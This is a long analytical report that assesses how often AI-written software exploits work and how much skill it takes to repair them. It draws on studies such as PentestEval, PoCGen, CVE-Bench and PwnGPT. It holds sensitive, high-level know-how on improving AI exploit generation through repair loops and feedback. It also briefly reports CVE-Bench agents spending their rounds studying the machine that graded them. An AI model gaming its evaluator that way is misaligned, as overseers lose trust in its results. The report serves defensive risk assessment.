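OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 17.0 out of 26 for remote code execution and 18.5 for path traversal. Scripts could earn up to 5 points for targeting the right flaw in the right way, up to 5 for reproducibility, 4 for avoiding damage, 4 for checking and reporting success, and smaller amounts for clarity, safeguards and documentation. A tidy, harmless script based on a misunderstanding of the flaw could therefore outscore an untidy one that works, so a score of 17 out of 26 is not a 65 per cent success rate.

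The scheme gives a quarter of a point if the exploit works on the first attempt. Assessors want to know how often code works without changes, but GPT-5.2 had to guess because Chen and colleagues left running the exploits to future work. A person or model reading the code can notice that it attacks the wrong component, but cannot establish that the target will respond as the code expects, that the faulty lines will execute, or that the attacker will gain anything. Finding out how often high-scoring exploits fail would require running at least a sample of them.

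The judge may also have biases. It compared each exploit with one reference solution, so it could have marked down working exploits that used a different method, and it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. GPT-5.2 came second in both categories of vulnerability, except for the top score in path traversal, which also went to o3, but the study doesn't show whether the judge favoured it. The Cisco team discuss such weaknesses and recommend keeping execution as the main test of correctness and using a model's judgement as a supplement.

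GPT-5 came last, but its low quality score probably reflects missing exploits more than bad ones. It received 4.1 points for remote code execution, more than half of them for checking and reporting success. Under the marking rules, that is the only category in which an answer with no real exploit can earn points. GPT-5 had also refused more than 82 per cent of exploit requests in early trials.

The team also tested fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, with Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. They trained it on exploits for about 4,500 vulnerabilities, after another model had cleaned up and rewritten the examples. Its score for remote code execution rose 43 per cent, from 6.58 to 9.38, but its score for path traversal fell from 13.53 to 10.18. The team hypothesises that path traversal exploits benefit from remembering simple attack patterns, while remote code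 execution exploits benefit from longer reasoning like that in the training examples.

Of the 2.8 points gained, 0.87 came from avoiding damage and 0.72 from reproducibility. Accuracy in targeting the flaw contributed only 0.26 and remained poor, at 1.03 out of 5. Fine-tuning may have made the exploits look more like good ones without making many more of them work.

Hidden retries also affect the success rate here. The fine-tuned model sometimes produced malformed or incomplete answers, so the team drew up to ten samples and rejected those with obvious formatting faults. Because the filter could not tell whether an exploit worked, this inflates the success rate less than picking the best of ten would. Still, a user who takes the first answer will sometimes get one that the filter would have rejected.

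### How often public exploit code works as published

A failure rate of around 80 per cent looks less damning when compared with the code that people publish. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public sources. Most were written by people, and some consist of instructions instead of code. They then randomly sampled 150 vulnerabilities that had at least one report, and recruited people with more than three years of security experience to reproduce the vulnerabilities.

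Two groups worked through all 150 vulnerabilities separately, then discussed and repeated any case on which they disagreed. At first they could use only what the reports contained, and they reproduced 42, or 28 per cent. They could then use their own knowledge and other tools, including language models, which brought the total to 118, or 79 per cent. They could not reproduce the remaining 32.

Reports that contained code did better than the average. Of 83 such cases, 34 (41 per cent) worked directly, 45 worked after further effort, and 4 never worked. The paper prints 51 per cent for those that worked directly, but its own counts give 41. The average effort was three hours. Of the 67 cases where the report described steps to carry out by hand, 8 worked directly and 28 never did, and the average effort was five and a half hours. The 41 per cent figure is the closer comparison for code from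 a language model.

The results are still not directly comparable with those of *PentestEval*. Dang and colleagues had their participants set up the vulnerable software themselves, whereas Yang and colleagues supplied a running target. But Dang's participants only had to trigger the vulnerability, while the models had to achieve an attacker's goal. The first difference makes the human-written code look worse and the second makes it look better, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

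Exploits published by people also fail for different reasons than those written by models. The team lists a cause for 69 of the 108 initial failures. In 47 cases the report was incomplete, in 16 the participants had trouble setting up the software, and in only 4 the proof of concept produced an error when run. In the wider collection, 58 per cent of reports gave the steps for triggering the flaw, and under 1 per cent included a way to recognise success. People publishing exploits tend to leave out what they know about their own set-up, whereas the models in *PentestEval* had a working target and made their mistakes in the exploit itself.

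This affects how much repair a failed exploit needs. A published proof of concept has usually worked at least once, on its author's machine, and the person repairing it is trying to recreate those conditions. That probably helps explain why 79 of the 83 with code worked in the end. An exploit that a model wrote without running has never been shown to work, so the person repairing it cannot assume that a working version exists. Two batches of code with the same first-run success rate could therefore need very different amounts of repair.

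Many vulnerabilities have no public exploit to compare the model's code with. Dang and colleagues found a proof of concept for only 21 per cent of the 234,982 CVE entries they examined, although the true share is higher because many reports omit the CVE identifier. Where no public exploit exists, an attacker who cannot write one has only the model's code to start from.

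## Sorting the mistakes by the skill needed to fix them

Most mistakes in failed exploits fall into three classes, and repairing each class takes different information and different skills.

### Three classes of mistake

Code-level mistakes, such as bad syntax or a missing library, are the easiest to notice because they produce an error message, usually with a line number. A general programmer can fix them using that message, the code and perhaps the library's documentation. A novice may also manage by giving the message to a model, the kind of repair Yang and colleagues tested.

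In a target mismatch, the code runs, but the target differs from the one the code was written for. For example, an attack may be written for badge kiosks that reserve memory for thirty letters, when the conference has rented a newer model that reserves forty. The kiosk prints a strange badge or freezes, with no message explaining why. Whoever repairs the code has to find out what the target is running and how it is configured, then work out which values in the code depend on those facts. Penetration testers do this routinely, but finding values that describe positions in memory usually takes an exploit developer with a debugger.

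Exploit logic is wrong when the code is based on a mistaken idea of how the vulnerability works. An attacker might believe that the kiosk fails when too many people use it at once, and write a program that submits hundreds of short names. The program runs without errors but would not work on any kiosk. Whoever fixes it has to understand the flaw itself, from the source code, the patch or the behaviour of the running program.

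| Class | How it shows itself | What the repairer needs | Lowest skill that plausibly suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-level mistake | The program stops with an error message | The message, the code, the library's documentation | General programmer, or a novice with a model |
| Target mismatch | The program runs, but the target refuses, behaves normally or crashes | The target's version and settings, and the values that depend on them | Penetration tester, or an exploit developer if the values concern memory |
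| Wrong exploit logic | The program runs without the intended effect, and may cause a crash | An understanding of how the flaw works in this software | Exploit developer, or a penetration tester for simple web flaws |

The last column is an inference, because nobody appears to have given the same faulty exploits to novices, programmers, testers and exploit developers and recorded who could get them working.

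The closest measurement comes from Dang and colleagues, whose participants repaired 76 published exploits that had failed at first. In 37 cases they used a language model to work out details missing from the report, such as the operating system, and in 27 they combined several reports on the same vulnerability. They used a model to diagnose errors in 9 cases and to rewrite the exploit for a different environment in 3. So about 84 per cent of the repairs consisted of supplying missing information, and few involved debugging. In one case a model traced an error to an incompatible compiler version, which the participants had not considered. The participants were experienced and the exploits were mostly written by humans, so the results are weak evidence of how well a novice would cope with a model's mistakes.

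Target mismatch and wrong logic can look the same, because in both cases the code runs and the attacker gets nothing. An assessor can tell them apart by running the code on a copy of the target that meets all the code's assumptions. If it still fails, the logic is probably wrong. Success can also be hard to recognize. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* points out that an attack on a website's database may return a normal page while leaking data, and that a bypassed login may look like an ordinary one.

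One exploit can also contain mistakes from several classes, and a syntax error hides the others until someone fixes it. It makes sense to classify each exploit by its hardest mistake to fix when estimating the skill an attacker needs.

### Mistakes on five teaching exercises

Jin and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of the mistakes models make when they write exploits without running them. They used five exercises from SEED Labs, a collection of security exercises for students. Each contains a small vulnerable program whose source code the models could read. Two exercises involve overflowing memory, one involves misusing a function that formats text, and two depend on timing. One of the timing exercises is based on Dirty COW, a well-known flaw in the Linux kernel.

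Solutions to such exercises may appear in training data, so the team tested each exercise in two forms. In the original form, they removed only the comments that guide students. In the other, they also replaced variable and function names with numbered labels, which made the program look unfamiliar without changing what it did. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and three smaller models that anyone can download: Llama 3, Dolphin-Mistral and Dolphin-Phi.

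Some models apparently solved the text-formatting exercise and one of the timing exercises in their original form, but none solved any of the renamed exercises. Dolphin-Mistral did best on the originals but made many more mistakes after the renaming, and the team suspects that it had trained on SEED material. Meaningful names may instead help models understand a program. If the models remembered solutions, their results on the originals are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar flaws. If they relied on names, the renamed exercises understate how well they would do with ordinary source code, which has meaningful names.

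*Beyond True or False* (2026) later reported that models were also sensitive to appearance when writing vulnerability reports. Changes to the surface of the code made ten models' reasoning about vulnerabilities fail more often. The models weren't writing exploits, so the result only indirectly supports the same conclusion about exploits.

The table shows the most common mistakes that Jin and colleagues found. The last column sorts them into the three classes described above and is not part of their study.

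| Exercise | Mistake | Share of attempts | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Part of the input too short | 60% | Mismatch or logic |
| Buffer overflow | Parts of the input in the wrong order | 30% | Logic |
| Return-to-libc (also a memory overflow) | Filler of the wrong size | 100% | Mismatch or logic |
| Return-to-libc | Wrong or missing addresses | 50% | Mismatch or logic |
| Format string | Input does not crash the program | 90% | Unclear |
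| Race condition | Attack not repeated | 60% | Logic |
| Race condition | Starting state not restored between tries | 60% | Logic |
| Dirty COW | Attack not repeated | 60% | Logic |
| Dirty COW | Added locks that prevent the attack | 60% | Logic |

Wrong sizes and addresses are hard to classify because they can have different causes. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model may have done the arithmetic badly, or may not have treated the size as dependent on a distance in memory. Someone has to correct the number if the arithmetic was wrong, but a model that missed the dependence may produce another wrong number when asked to try again.

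Race-condition attacks succeed only if two operations overlap in the right way, so one try will usually fail. The program has to keep trying, and restore the conditions the attack needs before each new try. Many of the generated exploits tried only once, and others repeated the attack without restoring the conditions. GPT-4o made this second mistake in the race-condition exercise, while Dolphin-Mistral restored the conditions in the renamed version but never repeated the attack.

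The added locks are an odder mistake. Locks make operations take turns, which is good practice in most software, but here they prevented the overlap that the attack depended on. The team speculates that the models had learned to associate locks with good code. More generally, they suggest that the models had learned what an attack looks like but not how it works, though they stress that they did not test this explanation.

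The percentages are rough because each exercise seems to have had ten attempts, one for each combination of five models and two versions, so a single attempt changes a figure by ten percentage points. The average also gives a very small model as much weight as GPT-4o. Llama 3 cooperated in only 27 per cent of its responses, and it is unclear how the team counted mistakes when a model mostly refused.

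### Why one or two errors may still be too many

GPT-4o typically made only one or two errors per attempt, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of significant potential. But a missing bracket and a misunderstood vulnerability each count as one error, even though the misunderstanding takes more skill to fix, so a low count doesn't mean the exploits nearly worked.

An exploit works only after someone has fixed every mistake in it. If a particular person fixes mistake i with probability q_i, and the repairs are independent, the chance of finishing an exploit with m mistakes is

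q_1 × q_2 × … × q_m.

Suppose a novice with a chatbot can fix any given syntax error 95 per cent of the time, but a mistaken idea about memory only 10 per cent of the time. The novice would then have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of repairing an exploit with ten syntax errors, but only a 10 per cent chance of repairing one with a single mistake about memory. These numbers are invented, but even if they were off by quite a lot, the exploit with fewer mistakes would still be harder to repair.

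The team's way of counting errors also makes the exploits look closer to working than they would to an attacker. The researchers had their own solutions to compare against, so they could see which part was wrong. An attacker without a solution sees only a program that runs and does nothing, and the mistake could be on any line.

The errors in the final code remained after up to fifteen rounds of advice from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had also written the exploit, it had repeatedly failed to find its own mistakes, so a novice who asked it to check once more would probably make little progress.

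"Nearly works" may be a fair description for an exploit developer, who could correct a wrong size in a small teaching program in minutes. An agent that can run the program might manage it too, because it could measure the distance in memory instead of guessing. Jin's models received advice but no results from running their code, so their errors are a poor guide to what an agent would leave unfixed. The models are also old. OpenAI and DeepSeek released reasoning models during the study, and the team left testing them to future work.

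### Failures that remained after running the code

*Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) describes a system that runs a model's code and returns any errors to the model for revision. The system reads a CVE record and its references, and identifies what must be true before and after a successful attack. It then builds the vulnerable software in one or more containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine, and writes an exploit. Revision is triggered when the code fails to compile or run.

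The system, which mainly used GPT-4o, reproduced 71 of 102 vulnerabilities published between 2020 and 2025. In 7 of the 71 cases, it reached its limit on revisions and needed brief help from a person. In 4, a person had to confirm the result. Success meant producing the flaw's expected effect, which could be only a crash or an overloaded processor, so many of the 71 may be far from giving an attacker control.

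The paper lists the reason for each of the 31 failures. "Code generation" means that the generated code never exercised the vulnerable function, and "environment" means that the system could not build the software it needed. Counting the entries by the language of the exploit gives this breakdown:

| Language | Code generation | Environment | Both | Could not be verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
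| Python | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Rust | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| JavaScript | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C++, Go, Java, shell and Erlang | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 31 |

The paper lists one of the C failures without a reason. That failure belongs with the unverifiable cases because, according to the paper's text, the flaw exists only in a version built with an Apple library, which the containers could not provide.

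Problems with the generated code contributed to 21 of the 31 failures. These were probably closer to wrong logic than to bad syntax, because the system kept returning compiler errors to the model until the code built. That should have removed most code-level mistakes, but a program that calls the wrong function may still compile. The model also sometimes wrote its own imitation of the vulnerable function, as happened in *PoC-Gym*, and the team added a separate review step to catch this.

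Environment problems contributed to 11 failures, but if the victim is already running the vulnerable software, an attacker needs to build it only to test the exploit privately first. People struggle with this step too. Dang's participants never managed to reproduce 32 vulnerabilities, in 22 cases because they could not set up the software.

The pattern by language is suggestive at best. Code generation played a part in 6 of 7 Rust failures and 5 of 6 JavaScript failures, but in none of the three C failures. Both C++ attempts failed, as did the only one in Erlang. Python has the most failures but also the most successes, so the table doesn't show that Python exploits are harder to write. These are the languages of the exploits, which may differ from those of the vulnerable software. The team also chose the vulnerabilities for variety rather than at random.

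Several cases show how much an error's source affects the repair. The code generated for a flaw in sudo, a Linux tool that grants administrator rights, was correct but had no effect. The test machine wasn't vulnerable because its version of Linux, Debian, had already fixed the flaw while keeping an old-looking version number. A penetration tester would probably recognise this mismatch, but a novice might spend days revising good code. In another case, GPT-4o used the threshold given in a flaw's official description, which was too low to trigger the flaw. An exploit for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL worked, but the automated test couldn't detect its effect, and the team confirmed it with a separate diagnostic tool.

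Lotfi and colleagues say people helped by asking the model targeted questions or checking results, and that nobody fixed the code by hand. This reduces the programming involved, but the person still has to know what to ask. The team does not report how much skill that took.

The paper also reports tests of other models on ten vulnerabilities that GPT-4o had solved in relatively few rounds. DeepSeek-V3 generated a correct environment for all ten, but it then produced faulty code in four cases, failed when the code ran in another four, and produced a working exploit in only two. The paper attributes such failures to faulty environments or small errors in the exploit logic, but at least half of DeepSeek-V3's failures came from the code. The comparison favors GPT-4o because it includes only vulnerabilities that GPT-4o had already solved.

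### Mistakes that newer agents still make

Agents have become much more capable since GPT-4o's release in 2024. Studies from 2026 still describe mistakes in all three classes, although an agent that can read error messages should fix many of the code-level ones before anyone sees them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) lists malformed commands and wrongly configured tools among its categories of failure. Another category, a form of target mismatch, covers agents that identified the right type of flaw but could not find the address or parameter where the target was vulnerable.

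Logic errors remain common on difficult targets. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), the most common failures were code that ran but didn't reach the flaw and agents that stopped too early.

Models also still struggle with attacks that depend on timing, though perhaps for a different reason than before. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) compares a purpose-built agent with Claude Code and finds that both fail on the same types of vulnerability, including those that depend on timing, almost regardless of difficulty. The paper attributes the timing failures to the agents' environment, which did not let them run several operations at once, so a better tool might solve the problem. Jin's models, by contrast, often wrote programs that never repeated the attack, and fixing those required a better understanding of how the attack works.

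The same agents missed flaws in an application's workflow, such as a shop letting a customer use one discount code twice. Each request in such an attack can be valid on its own, so the agent has to notice that the sequence makes no sense for the business. The agents also lost track of long attacks in which each step depended on the result of the last. According to the paper, both are failures of reasoning that better tools would not remove.

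Zhang, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, draw a similar distinction after reviewing 28 systems and testing five. Engineers can readily fix failures caused by missing tools or poor instructions, but planning failures persist even with good tools. The team finds that agents fail at planning for much the same reason whichever model they use: they cannot judge how difficult a task is while working on it, so they may not know when to switch to another line of attack. The team has an interest in this diagnosis being right, because it built its own agent around it, but the early stopping in the kernel study is consistent with the diagnosis.

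Planning failures do not fit neatly into the three classes, because they may leave no faulty exploit to repair. The agent may have chosen the wrong flaw to exploit, or stopped halfway through a promising attack. Whoever takes over has to read what it tried, decide which findings to trust and choose where to continue. That probably takes at least a penetration tester's skill, even when all the code the agent wrote runs correctly.

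## Measuring how much an agent repairs by itself

An agent that can run its own code may correct mistakes before anyone else sees them. The share of repairs it makes itself depends on how many tries it gets and how much it can learn from each failure.

### What an agent learns from a failed run

In each round of the repair loop, the agent runs the exploit and applies a success check. If the exploit fails the check, the agent looks for the cause and writes a new version. The agent stops when the exploit passes or when rounds, time or money run out.

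Error messages expose most mistakes in the code, but when the code runs without errors and has no effect, the agent learns little unless it can inspect the target.

Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel (2026), in *PoCGen*, describe a system that can. It writes exploits for flaws in npm packages, ready-made pieces of JavaScript code that programmers download and build into their own software. After a failure, the system can give the model several kinds of feedback:

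| Feedback | Mistake it can expose | Available from a stranger's system? |
|---|---|---|
| Error message from the exploit | Bad syntax, wrong use of a function, a missing file | Usually |
| Source code around the flaw | A check that blocks the attacker's input | Only if the code is public |
| Record of which lines ran | An attack that never reached the flaw | No |
| Values of variables during the run | A wrong idea of the program's state | No |
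| The input as it reached the dangerous operation | Changes the target made to the input on the way | No |

The last column is an inference about someone attacking over a network. An attacker who installs the same software privately can collect all five kinds. Installing it is easy if it is a public package but may be impossible if it is a company's own application.

Even with good feedback, the loop can be slow. In one case, the first exploit named a folder that did not exist, so the program stopped before it reached the vulnerable line. The model tried another folder that was also missing and got the same error. Several rounds later, after asking for more of the source code, it added a step that created the folder. That repair was possible because the exploit and the package ran on the same machine. A remote attacker might have no way to create the folder.

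### Repair on 560 JavaScript flaws

Simsek and colleagues ran the system three times on 560 published vulnerabilities, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a low reasoning setting. On average it exploited 395 of them, or 71 per cent, excluding false successes, which a team member removed by inspecting each result by hand. Only 27 per cent of the successes came from the first attempt.

On these figures, about 107 of the 560 exploits worked at once, an unmodified success rate of 19 per cent. The system then repaired about 288 of the other 453, a repair share of 64 per cent, and left about 165 for a person. A user with only a chatbot should expect a lower unmodified success rate, because the system included in each request a trace of the attacker's input through the package, examples of normal use, and exploits for three similar flaws.

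Successful exploits took four rounds of refinement on average, out of a maximum of thirty. The system failed on 29 per cent of the vulnerabilities. It used all thirty rounds on only 4 per cent, so that figure does not measure the share that repair cannot fix. It ran out of tokens on another 3.6 per cent, and two smaller groups account for 2.4 per cent. The remaining failures probably include apparent successes that manual checking showed to be false, and cases where the system gave up before writing anything because it could not trace the input to a dangerous operation.

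The success check caused at least one failure. It required the exploit to run a particular command, but the package removed a character that the command needed, so no exploit could have passed and more rounds would not have helped. A human-written exploit with a different effect works on the same flaw. Counting this case as beyond the model's skill would be a mistake.

The team switched off parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. Without error messages in the feedback, the system exploited 376 vulnerabilities, 19 fewer than before. Without the debugger, which supplies the values of variables, it exploited 377. Removing the examples of normal use cut the total to 196, and removing the traces cut it to 115. Knowing how the package works therefore helped far more than any one kind of feedback. But the loop kept running in all these tests, and one kind of feedback may have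 made up for the loss of another, so the small drops don't show that feedback as a whole adds little.

A comparison with a general-purpose agent supports this reading. The agent used the same model and vulnerability reports, could run commands and read the errors, and had up to thirty steps. It exploited 28 of 100 vulnerabilities drawn from the same collection, so having a repair loop was evidently not enough for most of them.

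The system also exploited 76 of 126 vulnerabilities reported after the model's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain most of its success. One printed example, an exploit for the archive-unpacking package tar-fs, is doubtful. It is supposed to make a file appear outside the folder chosen for unpacking, but the code chooses the computer's top-level folder and then places the file inside it, which a patched version would probably also allow. If so, the exploit is a false success that passed the automatic check. Also running every exploit against the patched version would catch such cases.

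### Extrapolating from the first attempt

It is tempting to predict the result of many attempts from the success rate of the first, using the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.18 and n = 5 it gives 63 per cent, but only if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible for the model and that it succeeds on each of the others 30 per cent of the time. The first attempt still succeeds in 0.6 × 0.30 = 18 per cent of cases, but five attempts yield

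0.6 × (1 − 0.7^5) ≈ 50 per cent.

The gap between the two calculations widens with more attempts. After twenty, the first gives 98 per cent, while the second can never exceed 60. Both cases have the same average first-attempt rate, so an assessor cannot tell from that rate which one applies. A better forecast requires running each task many times and looking at the tasks separately.

Few studies measure how much an agent repairs by itself. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic gave models the patches for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for code that crashed the old version but not the new one. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 11 of the 18 flaws when given three tries at each, but in 50 trials per flaw it succeeded every time on only one. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, succeeded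 on 14 with three tries and succeeded in all 50 trials on 7. Opus 4.8's best-of-three score therefore includes many flaws on which a single run might fail. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the code only had to cause a crash.

Each repair round depends on the ones before it. Useful feedback should make the next version more likely to work than a fresh answer, but the model also sees its earlier reasoning and may keep returning to the same mistaken idea. If every flaw in the npm packages had the same 19 per cent chance of being exploited on each try, thirty independent tries would almost never all fail. The system's success rate stopped at 71 per cent, so some flaws must have been much harder for it than others.

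### Repair on smart contracts

*Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much having up to four turns helped a model exploit smart contracts. The model wrote an exploit and a test for it. If either failed to compile or the test failed, the system returned the scripts and error messages for the model to correct. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

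| Type of flaw | One turn | Up to four turns | Repair share | Four independent tries, all contracts equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-entering a contract before it updates its records | 33% | 71% | 57% | 80% |
| Missing permission checks | 28% | 65% | 51% | 73% |
| Arithmetic | 42% | 59% | 29% | 89% |
| Denial of service | 18% | 44% | 32% | 55% |
| Manipulated timestamps | 12% | 39% | 31% | 40% |
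| Overall | 27% | 58% | 42% | 72% |

The paper says that repair "almost doubles" the success rate, but its figures show slightly more than a doubling. They do not show how much of the gain came from the feedback, because asking four times for a fresh answer would also have raised the rate, by up to the amount in the last column. The contracts surely differ in difficulty, so fresh answers would have raised it by less than that, and feedback may well have helped. Measuring the effect of feedback would require a second group of runs with four fresh tries and no error messages.

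The table also fits poorly with the paper's main results. It gives a success rate of 71 per cent for re-entry flaws after repair, but no model in the main experiment exceeded 63 per cent on them, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same runs. Taking the doubling as a rough estimate of the effect is safer than relying on individual rows.

Syntax errors accounted for 42 per cent of all failed attempts, and faulty tests for another 33 per cent. In 15 per cent the code ran but broke none of the safety rules whose violation counted as success, and in 10 per cent the model had misunderstood the contract's state or sequence of operations. Three quarters of the failures were therefore mistakes that a compiler or a competent programmer could catch, although Xiao, Wang and colleagues blame the limits of the models' reasoning. The large share of such mistakes is probably why four turns helped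 so much. Some of them will have hidden deeper errors, however, which the repair loop would find only in a later round, if at all.

The main experiment used small benchmark contracts that a model had rewritten for a newer version of the programming language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of five models, exploited 73 of 114. In another experiment, on at least 38 contracts that criminals had attacked, it exploited four, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 exploited one each. The models had the source code and information about where the flaw lay in both experiments. The real contracts often required calls to several other contracts.

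A successful exploit did not always produce money for the attacker. In one real case, the model's exploit created tokens without permission, which counted as success because it broke a safety rule. The human expert's version also exchanged the tokens for money. Someone using the model's code would still have to work out that step, which requires knowledge of the market more than programming skill.

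### One-day experiments from 2024 to 2026

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on real software, which drew both media attention and criticism. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they collected 15 flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications, and gave an agent the published description of each flaw, a terminal, a browser and web search. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five runs. Nine other models and two standard security tools exploited none, although the team could not run the security tools on every target.

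GPT-4 succeeded in 40 per cent of individual runs. Five independent runs at that rate would solve 92 per cent of equally difficult tasks, or about 14 of 15, so the simple formula comes close here. But 15 tasks are too few to show whether all were equally difficult or a few were impossible. The 40 per cent rate also reflects the agent's chance to correct itself during a run, which took more than twenty actions on average. The paper does not report how often the agent's first code worked.

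When the team withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7 per cent. Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five cases and exploited only one of those, so the descriptions must have helped with more than identifying the flaw.

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, soon suggested that GPT-4 was retrieving and assembling other people's work. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he reported finding public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. All were simple and linked from the flaws' entries in the US government's vulnerability database, so an agent with web search could have found them too. On this view, it made no difference that 11 of the 15 flaws had become public after GPT-4's training data ended. Rohlf also objected that the sample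 was tiny, that it favoured flaws that were easy to reproduce, and that nobody could check the agent's work because the team had released neither its code nor its outputs. The team had withheld its prompts at OpenAI's request.

Rohlf then gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. This single try, apparently made without a target to test on, does not show how an agent would do with the same description. But the main objection is persuasive, because the paper offers no evidence that the agent wrote its exploits without help from public ones.

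The objection limits how widely the result applies, but the result should still concern an assessor. Attackers can search the web too, and an agent that finds a public exploit, adapts it to a target and gets it working has done much of a penetration tester's job. The 87 per cent figure is weak evidence about flaws with no public exploit, which appear to be the majority by Dang and colleagues' count.

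Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, a study that shares three authors with the 2024 paper, meet several of these objections, whether or not they meant it as a reply. They rebuilt 40 web applications with flaws rated critical, published their code and data, and replaced human judgement with an automatic check. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight effects, such as reading a secret table in the database, logging in as administrator or making the site unresponsive. Using GPT-4o and five tries per flaw, the best agents succeeded on 25 per cent of the flaws with the description and 13 per cent without it. (The introduction attaches the 13 per cent to the tests with the description, but the results and the conclusion agree on 25.)

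Several differences could explain the fall from 87 to 25 per cent:

- The samples differ. Many of the 2024 flaws had very short public exploits, while Zhu and colleagues took critical flaws from a six-week period. Severity ratings measure harm as well as ease of attack, so a critical flaw is not always a difficult one.
- The later agents had to stop after 30 rounds. In 2024, GPT-4 averaged more than 30 actions on three of the flaws it exploited, and one success took 100. Rounds and actions are not quite the same unit, but the limit may have cost the later agents some successes.
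- The agents themselves differed, as did the method of judging success.

GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, so a weaker model does not explain the lower result. Without the descriptions, the later agents did no worse than GPT-4, scoring 13 per cent against its 7. Adding the descriptions raised the score by 80 percentage points in 2024 but only 12 in 2025. One would expect this if the descriptions had led GPT-4 to ready-made exploits, but nobody has confirmed it by changing one condition at a time.

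The logs from CVE-Bench also show agents recovering from failed attempts. One agent tried the wrong network port, received a specific error, corrected the port and exploited the flaw. In another case, a standard tool confirmed that a database was vulnerable, but the supervising agent told its team to write an attack by hand. All twelve handwritten attempts failed, and the team learned little from them. It then returned to the tool, which extracted the data at once.

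Zhu and colleagues name insufficient exploration, misuse of tools and weak reasoning among the common causes of failure. Some agents spent their rounds studying the machine that graded them. The check also counts an attack as successful if it uses a different flaw from the listed one. On a payroll system, for example, an agent logged in as administrator through an easier flaw in the login form.

The two papers also differ widely on how much human work an agent replaces. The 2024 team assumed that an expert would need 30 minutes per vulnerability, at a cost of $25, compared with $8.80 for a successful exploit by GPT-4. The later team needed between 5 and 24 hours to set up and exploit each flaw by hand. Much of that time went into building the target, which an attacker may not need to do, but half an hour still looks optimistic for any flaw without a public exploit.

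By 2026, there was less reason to suspect that agents merely look up exploits. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave their models no internet access and removed the maker's test for the flaw from each patch, so the models had to work out the trigger from the rest of the patch. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview still triggered most of the 18 Firefox flaws, though the older Opus 4.5 triggered only 2. These results cannot extend the series from 87 to 25 per cent, because a patch gives more technical detail than a description, a browser engine is a harder target than most web applications, and a crash is a lower standard of success than any useful attack on a website's data.

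### What a captured flag proves

CTF challenges seem to avoid many of these problems, since an agent either obtains the secret string or doesn't. Peng, Ye and colleagues (*PwnGPT*, 2025) collected 19 challenges in which the attacker has only a compiled program and must exploit a memory or number-handling flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 5 (26 per cent) when given the whole program translated back into readable code. Their system first extracts the relevant functions and technical details, then asks the model for an exploit, tests it and returns any errors to the model. With this system, o1-preview solved 11 (58 per cent), and GPT-4o's total rose from 4 to 7.

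Five experts assigned those scores by majority judgement, not by counting captured flags. They excused wrong distances in memory, faulty input and output formats, and a missing instruction that some programs need. Code with these errors may well fail as delivered, so the 58 per cent is better understood as the share of challenges for which the model had a sound plan and an exploit developer could have finished the code. A novice would be stopped by wrong distances in memory, which Jin and colleagues found to be among the most common mistakes.

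Repair contributed almost nothing to the improvement. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues made 30 attempts, of two rounds each, to repair failed exploits by Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model. Three attempts turned code that would not run into code that would, but none fixed an exploit whose plan was unworkable. The gains for o1-preview and GPT-4o came from better preparation before the first attempt, much as traces and examples mattered most on the npm packages. The repair test was small, with only two rounds and one fairly weak model, and newer models may do better.

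Repair may have been so hard because GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly in its plans rather than its code. When experts supplied the essential facts about each of the 19 challenges, the model produced a correct plan of attack for 9, but wrote acceptable code for its own plan, right or wrong, in 17. Most of its faulty exploits would therefore have implemented a wrong plan correctly, with no error message to reveal the mistake.

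Where organisers do require the flag, it is strong evidence. The agent cannot guess a random string, so it must have broken the system, found a leak or received help. The flag also proves more than a crash does, because the attacker has to gain something. But it records one success on one copy of the program, so an assessor cannot tell from it how many attempts came before, whether the same code would work again, or whether it would work on a slightly different version.

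A player also knows from the start that a challenge contains a flaw, that it can be exploited, and usually where to look, while a real attacker has to find these things out. Defences tend to be light. Only one of the 19 programs had all four of the protections that Peng and colleagues list, and their system failed to gather the information needed to attack it. The team took its challenges from public collections that include players' solutions, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data.

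Besides the challenges, the team tried the system on two published vulnerabilities in real software, a backdoor in a file-transfer server and a login bypass in a library for secure connections. It solved neither. It failed on the backdoor because the compiled program lacked the function names that the system relied on to find relevant code, and on the login bypass because the flaw lay in logic spread over more functions than the system could collect.

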